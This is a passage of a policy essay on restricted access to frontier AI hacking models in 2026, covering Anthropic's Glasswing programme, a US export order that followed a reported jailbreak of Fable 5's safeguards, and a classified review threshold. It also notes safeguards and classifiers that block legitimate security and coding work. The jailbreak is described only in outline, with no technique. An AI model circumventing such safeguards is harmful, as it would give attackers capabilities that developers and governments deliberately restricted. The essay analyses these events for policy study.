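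Each additional user also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that every organisation has an independent 0.5% chance per year of letting an intruder use its access. The chance of at least one such leak in a year is then about 22% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) and about 63% with 200. According to ThePrint, Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside vendor on the day of its announcement. But Anthropic can cut off an intruder who uses somebody else's account, which it could not do if the intruder had stolen a copy of the model. The risk also depends on an organisation's security, not its nationality, so it is a better argument for strict entry requirements than for a mostly American list.

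By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Those repairs protect Firefox users in every country, including countries with no organisation in the programme.

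Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 (about 14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Having more organisations search the same code would have made little difference while so many known flaws remained unpatched.

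The shortage of open-source maintainers was no reason to deny access to a payment company that wanted to search its own private code. Anthropic itself observed that businesses repair their own software faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. Exclusion also harmed companies like Razorpay most, because nobody else's patch will fix a flaw in their systems.

A patch can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, since attackers can study the change to find the flaw it fixes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that ThePrint cites, calculated that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed exploitation had fallen from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. India's cybersecurity agency told organisations to apply critical patches within 24 hours. A large American bank may manage that, but a small public hospital in a poor country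 probably won't, even though it gets the same patch for free.

### What Anthropic and its partners stood to gain

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It describes selective access as a way to keep hacking abilities in good hands and still make money from them. The credits were partly a free trial, after which participants would pay listed prices. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, also host the model for other participants on their cloud platforms. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their competitors could not use the model unless Anthropic admitted them too. This is close to what Salop and Scheffman described, except that rivals lose time and knowledge instead of paying compliance fees.

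Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, the day before it announced the expansion. Investors surely welcomed wider access to the model, but the company had been trying to expand since April, so the timing is weak evidence that it did so to please them. Anthropic also gave up revenue by keeping its best model off the market. And it gave early access to its AI competitors Google and Microsoft, which a company mainly trying to hold back rivals would have left out.

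The exclusive period nominally ended on 9 June, nine weeks after the launch, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. But Fable 5 passed some high-risk cybersecurity requests to an older model, and the company admitted that this would also divert some legitimate security work. The public therefore got most of the new model's general abilities, while Glasswing members received Mythos 5 and kept their advantage in cybersecurity.

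### OpenAI's vetted access and its offer to Europe

OpenAI was running a similar system, called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Decoder describes three levels: the public GPT-5.5 with ordinary restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses least and is for authorised attempts to break into a system. An example from OpenAI shows that the public model may refuse to help a user reproduce a published flaw and suggest applying to the programme.

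In May, while Europe was still waiting for Mythos, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own new model. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, had also begun contacting member governments. Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish companies BBVA and Telefónica already had access to GPT-5.5, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. Osborne argued that AI developers alone should not determine what is safe (Quartz, 2026), but OpenAI still did the vetting.

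The Financial Times described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as having similar capabilities to Mythos and a larger group of trusted users. This gave Europe an alternative, though both companies still decided for themselves whom to trust. Anthropic made its own offer to ENISA within about three weeks. Competition may have hastened that offer, but the Commission had also warned that it could seek access under its new enforcement powers from August. The rival model also weakened the safety case for Anthropic's short list, because denying an organisation access to Mythos protects less when it can get a similar model elsewhere.

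### Telling a safety list from a customer list

An attempt to protect the most people would also have included many rich companies, so Anthropic's motives are easier to judge from cases where safety and commerce would lead to different choices. India's Unified Payments Interface handles more than 18 billion transactions a month, and an attack on it could plausibly affect more than 100 million people. Yet ThePrint found no Indian bank, government agency or telecom operator in the programme that spring, while JPMorganChase had been a partner from the start. Anthropic may have doubted the security of organisations it knew less well, or begun with the ones it could reach quickly. Either could be a good reason, but a rejected applicant would need to know which one applied.

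Anthropic has since written down much more of its reasoning. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* opens the first level to individual researchers as well as organisations after an identity check, and the company aims to answer within two days. The second is for teams that test defences by attacking them. A small firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and evidence of recent work. These criteria concern competence and security, and a newcomer can meet them and compete with CrowdStrike without first becoming an important customer.

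The highest level covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into this level. A new applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what the second level does not let it do. Running critical infrastructure is not enough. If the early members did not have to meet the same requirements, they have kept a privilege because of when they joined, much as the five nuclear-weapon states did.

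Price also affects access. A company that chose users on safety grounds would subsidise important organisations that could not afford the model. Anthropic has done this for open-source software, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the most recent example, a fund of $35 million in credits. But the verification programme requires a paid plan or account, and a public hospital that meets every security condition might still be unable to pay for a thorough search of its code.

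Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days, but the same company decides. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects like this one. If that body also heard appeals, it could overrule a decision by Anthropic that favoured a customer. It would do less to address Nugraha's complaint if all its members came from the countries that already had access.

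## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about who could use its best models. On 9 June the company had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for members of Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold both from all foreign nationals, and the company shut them down for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June.

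### Amazon's warning

Anthropic had told the government about the planned launch several times and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The think tank CEPA says the United States and Britain both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but it also develops competing models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent about the weakness and his worries over the hacking abilities of every company's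 frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

Amazon's motives are unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. A ban on Fable 5 might help Amazon as a competitor but would hurt it as an investor and reseller, and its investment was probably worth more than any sales its own models would gain.

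Some officials had wanted controls before Amazon called. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

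On Friday 12 June, after hours of talks, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the weakness was minor and left them up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off Americans too.

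### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

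Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

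The regulation might justify a ban on users in China, but it is hard to see how it justifies one on users in Canada. The Act has a wider reach, but it requires the Commerce Department to consult other agencies and give public notice before identifying an emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the department had done so, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

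Both grounds apply only if there is an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably qualify. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

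Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument the department could make in reply, that access may eventually give away some of the technology because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Handing over source code can be a deemed export, but handing over the compiled program is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

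*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework "facially plausible". It also raises the possibility that individual answers count as controlled technology when they contain information needed for a cyberattack, which might cover a working exploit. To justify a ban on every answer, including contract summaries, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

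No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software developers work in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order. It argued in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained" (Business Today, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The order lasted 18 days, so it could harm a small company before a court had time to decide a lawsuit. The government could therefore use the same power again without having defended it in court.

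### The dispute over the criterion

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported that every model the company later tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese Kimi K2.7 and its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. The company also distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one thing it should refuse, from a universal one, which unlocks a class of harmful abilities. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model over one of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

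David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said the weakness made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly used export controls when the company refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. An official added that other public models were below Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the government first.

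Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while officials judged it by what the model could do if more of its safeguards failed. The officials' approach is reasonable in principle. A small weakness is more worrying in a very capable model than in a mediocre one, because the next person to probe it may get much further. But this approach requires evidence that the weakness could lead further, and the government published none. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but it could not establish the basis for that suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

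The officials' standard was also vague. "Mythos level" refers to one company's product, and nobody outside the government could tell which abilities put a model at that level. In June the government applied the standard only to Anthropic, which fed suspicion that the order was punishment for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied this, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

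Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have that power over models that independent assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. As far as the public knows, the June order involved no independent assessment.

Few outsiders saw the evidence for the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical committee, read Amazon's report and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the order "heavy-handed and hasty". She concludes that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to stop that would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic chose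 to show her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

More than 100 security leaders and experts made a similar case in an open letter, calling Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Most of them had not read the report, so their letter is better evidence about what other models can do than about the bypass. If they are right, Anthropic had less reason to keep Mythos from the public.

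### What Anthropic did to get its models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that it had treated as a reason for the ban.

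The company also made four commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
- It will report serious jailbreaks quickly and share its intelligence about attackers before publishing it.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
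- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic was already doing with the government, and it is unclear which ones officials demanded and which the company volunteered. A large company can lend the government staff and computing power, but a smaller one would struggle if officials came to expect the same from every developer at this level. No law would have imposed that burden or set its size. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A licensing authority would describe its work this way, though Congress had not created one.

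Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. These criteria are more precise than "Mythos level", and by Anthropic's account Amazon's finding would score low on the first. The same jailbreak would score lower as existing tools improve, much as the Diffusion Rule exempted closed models once a better open one existed. But the companies writing the scale are among those that will be judged by it. Anthropic has invited others to join, and the draft would be more credible if smaller developers and independent researchers had an equal part in it.

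### Who kept access and who gained customers

The order named only the two newest models, so it did not touch the earlier Mythos Preview or anything made by Anthropic's competitors.

| Model | 13–25 June | 26–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing members that still had it | Same | Same |
| Mythos 5 | No customers | Selected American organisations | Selected American organisations, with others to follow after talks with the government |
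| Fable 5 | No customers | No customers | Public worldwide |
| GPT-5.5 | Public | Public | Public |
| GPT-5.6 | Not yet released | Small group of partners | Wider release planned within weeks |

Glasswing members therefore kept much of their advantage in finding flaws, while a security company outside the programme lost the best model it had been able to buy. The exemption of 26 June widened this gap by restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but not to foreign members of the same programme. After the order ended, no rule excluded those foreign members, but Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government before readmitting them.

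OpenAI briefly gained a small advantage because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Anthropic, which had just filed for a stock market listing, had to withdraw its best product. On 25 June, however, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, the first such request to an American AI company. The next day, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that only a small group of trusted partners would get the new models at first, and that the company had told the government who they were. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials approved customers case by case, and it was unclear what made a customer eligible.

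The treatment of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that officials meant what they said about a bar. OpenAI reported that Sol, the largest model in the series, was competitive with Mythos Preview in a test of exploit-writing, which put it close to the level officials had described. But OpenAI received a request before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after launch, when hundreds of millions of users depended on its products. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, though it had good reason to agree after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners".

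Developers of open-weight models used the order in their advertising. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promoted it as a model any business could run on its own machines, regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser deny that the timing was a coincidence. The marketing was surely a response to the order, but the developers must have been preparing their releases already, because a model can't be trained overnight. The order lasted less than three weeks, and it is hard to know how many customers they gained from it.

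The order was a poor way to keep technology from China, where Anthropic already prohibited use of its products. In Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, guest Chris McGuire discussed a policy that cut Canadians off from the models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China.

### What revocable access means for other countries

French politicians called the shutdown a warning. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis rejects the idea that the shutdown was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, since Americans lost access as well, but a hospital in Lyon would lose the same service whether or not anyone meant to harm it.

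*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of what the June order means for "dependent states", its term for every country except the United States and China. Those two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The order showed that a government can withdraw a model at any time without notice, published criteria or exceptions for allies, and usually without contractual remedy for customers. Buying the same model through several cloud companies gave no protection, because the order applied to the developer and all of the companies lost the model at once.

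Woodward and Rogoyski warn that defenders may lose access while attackers keep it. Criminals and foreign spies can run open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts with closed ones, so a country might face AI-assisted attacks when its security teams have lost their best tools. They call this mainly a future risk. Most intruders still use basic weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, and probably few organisations suffered a breach because Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days. A ban of a year or two would be much more serious.

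Few countries could respond by building a frontier model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would cost $3–5 billion and need 130–180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, Britain's leading public supercomputer for AI, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures, though the events of June suggest that some would work better than others.

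One option is to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. A second American supplier would have helped, since GPT-5.5 stayed available. But within two weeks the White House had limited OpenAI's next model as well, so two American suppliers are not independent sources of the newest technology. A Chinese supplier would be independent of Washington, but Beijing could impose its own restrictions.

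The open-weight reserve is a stronger idea, provided that a country stores the weights itself and has the computers to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough computing for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends running its 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model, Kimi K3, on at least 64 AI chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, the chips for a single installation would cost about $2.6 million, not counting the building, power and staff. Even a fairly poor country could afford one installation, though it would need many to serve a whole government.

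Such a reserve would be weakest at the task that caused the dispute. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. A defender who relied on Kimi K3 would probably miss some flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. Kimi K3 may be good enough for sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. The reserve's chips are another weakness because most are American designs. The US export rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, so those countries would have to build up the reserve before they needed it.

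Woodward and Rogoyski also want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and compensation. A contract promising customers 30 days' notice would have been useless in June, since Anthropic itself got 90 minutes. An exception for allies would have spared Britain and France, but it would have recreated something like the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, with Kenya and Indonesia outside it. Published criteria would help those countries more, because anyone could check whether a restriction followed the criteria.

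Their own history of satellite navigation gives a reason to doubt such promises. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A guarantee is more credible when the country receiving it could retaliate if it were broken. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines the world's leading chipmakers need, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Most developing countries have nothing comparable and would have to bargain as a group.

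Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries with little money to put ordinary security first, judging that a pound spent on patching, passwords and monitoring almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. This is their strongest recommendation, because it would reduce the damage from an attack whether or not the defenders had access to a frontier model at the time.

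## The classified American threshold for frontier models

Ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, President Trump set up a separate process for reviewing powerful models before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies with a classified test of hacking ability. Only the government can apply this test, whereas a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance with a short formula.

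### What the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop the test and determine the threshold. The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking. The director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking.

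The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports usually describe it as the wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait well over 30 days for a covered model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released before the framework was finished, spent 13 days with selected partners before its public launch on 9 July.

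Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws, including export controls. The June order against Anthropic therefore did not breach the text. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced into the review could not rely on section 3(c) to sue.

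Testing capability directly has an advantage over measuring compute because it can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But the order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could design a new pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a leaked draft from May. The draft's section 3 is almost identical to the final version, with the same role for the NSA and the same denial of licensing power, but it would have given the government up to 90 days with a model.

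Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks had called the president to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and slow American companies down. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, lists Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among the other opponents and says that OpenAI supported the order. Trump signed the 30-day version on 2 June.

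Shortening the review period from 90 days to 30 greatly reduces both the government's workload and the delay for developers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have about six models to examine at once under 90-day reviews and about two under 30-day reviews. If a new model stays ahead of its competitors for six months, a 90-day delay uses up half of that lead and a 30-day delay uses up a sixth. The delay may be shorter still if the company runs its own final tests during the review.

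### What is known about the framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the government was also talking to "many more" companies.

Officials briefed the industry on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds Google, but cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Semafor reported that the government had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Some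 small companies may have attended the briefing, but only three companies, all among the largest laboratories, are known to have commented before the framework was finished.

The public knows about the contents from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. The table compares the order's text with their accounts, mainly those in Axios' *Scoop*.

| Matter | Text of the order | Sources' account of the framework |
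|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release |
| When to submit a model | Developers may ask about models "under development" | As close to public release as possible |
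| Who is responsible | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from several agencies conduct the review |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

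The sources said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If they are right, even the companies that have seen it may struggle to tell which models it covers.

The limit on employees' access is ambiguous too. Nolan takes it to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use their new model during the review. That would heavily burden laboratories that use unreleased models for their own research, but it would address a danger that most proposals leave out. The limit may instead apply to government employees, since the order requires protection against insiders when the government receives a model.

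### How much needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer could train a model on a published test until its score no longer reflected its real ability. A realistic hacking test may also contain working attacks on software that people still use, which criminals could copy. Organisations that set medical exams also keep their questions secret, but they tell candidates what the exam covers and how to appeal.

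The argument for secrecy is weaker for the threshold. A developer that knew the threshold might adjust a model to score just below it. But a company can decline a voluntary review, so it has little reason to cheat unless refusing would harm it. A secret threshold is therefore easier to justify if the review is compulsory in practice, which the government denies. Officials could also keep the exact score secret and publish a description of the abilities that put a model over the threshold, such as taking control of a well-defended network without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes how far models get in its simulated attacks.

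Secrecy about the procedure is the hardest to justify. A developer needs to know who will decide, how long the decision will take, what protects its model in the meantime and whether it can challenge the result. A hacker would learn almost nothing useful from the answers. The criteria for selecting trusted partners would not help an intruder choose a target, though the partners' names might.

The order classifies the testing process but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling", and Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else.

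In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, described in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. The government had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

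The government could have removed much of this advantage and still protected its secrets by briefing every developer that signed a confidentiality agreement. The order already allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials apparently did not offer such briefings, which strengthens the complaint about incumbents.

### Who gains and who loses customers

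The review burdens the leading laboratories most directly, because they may have to delay a release and hand over their most valuable product. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. Open-weight developers and companies further behind can release their models immediately, which Nolan notes may help them catch up.

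Exempt developers could also lose customers. A bank or a government contractor might prefer a model that federal experts have examined, and Nolan reports that some in the industry fear customers will move to "government-approved" closed models. A month's delay costs a developer at most about a twelfth of a year's sales, or roughly 8%, so an exempt developer that loses more than that to reviewed competitors is worse off that year, leaving aside the cost of the review itself. It may not be able to volunteer for review, because companies that work with open weights don't know whether the government would accept their models.

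It is too early to say how many customers will care about the review. The order does not provide for a certificate, and a model can go through the review without anyone declaring it safe. Customers may learn of a review only if the developer announces it, as Google did in July when it said the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. A large company could still feature such an announcement prominently in its marketing.

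A hidden threshold is worst for a challenger with a closed model close to the frontier. Suppose a hypothetical start-up spends $20 million a month and has $60 million left when its model is ready. A 30-day review would use up a third of its remaining money. With a year's warning, the start-up could have raised more or removed hacking material from the training data. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria. They can ask, but the order sets no deadline for a reply, and officials reportedly want to see models that are nearly finished, by which time the start-up has already paid for the training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face the same formal uncertainty, but after months of talks with officials they probably have a much better idea of where the threshold is.

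Most small developers are far below that threshold, and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. The framework therefore burdens fewer small companies than some critics suggest, but those few are the most likely to threaten the leading developers.

The choice of trusted partners affects many more companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, concede that a secret benchmark and a government role in choosing partners give officials "a lever to pick winners and losers". Early access could give a security company the same head start that Project Glasswing gave CrowdStrike. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This could help institutions that a commercial customer list might miss, but the order gives them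 no way to apply.

Foreign developers have another reason to hesitate. Ropes & Gray warns that sending a model to an American signals intelligence agency may raise national security concerns in the developer's own country. A French laboratory could decline the review, but if American customers came to expect one, it would have to risk losing either their business or its government's trust.

### The charge of a de facto licence

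The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's actions together amount to a licensing regime. Its evidence includes the export order against Anthropic, which came less than two weeks after the White House had denied any licensing power, and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. According to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), the White House had also pressed Meta in June to join the companies already submitting models. Companies that have seen these events may treat a government request as an instruction.

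Free-market critics make the same charge as the progressive Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. When Trump signed the order, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation. This does not contradict the critics, whose charge concerns only the most capable models.

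The critics are right about the pressure on the leading laboratories in June and July. Less evidence exists about the framework itself, because nobody has publicly identified a model that officials blocked under it. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving early access to the Republican National Committee and denying it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it without published criteria.

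Frazier and Rozenshtein made the best case for the order in May, when it seemed to have been abandoned. They argued that without a settled process, the government would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. A major AI-enabled attack might then provoke much harsher rules, written in a panic. Their argument supports having a framework, but secrecy leaves part of the problem unsolved, because although the companies inside the framework may now have stable terms, everyone else must still guess what they are.

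In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how a company could rebut the evidence against its model or appeal (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the testing, and how officials would treat developers with similar models consistently. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would have been a sensible way to separate the procedure from the test questions.

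### Three bills in Congress

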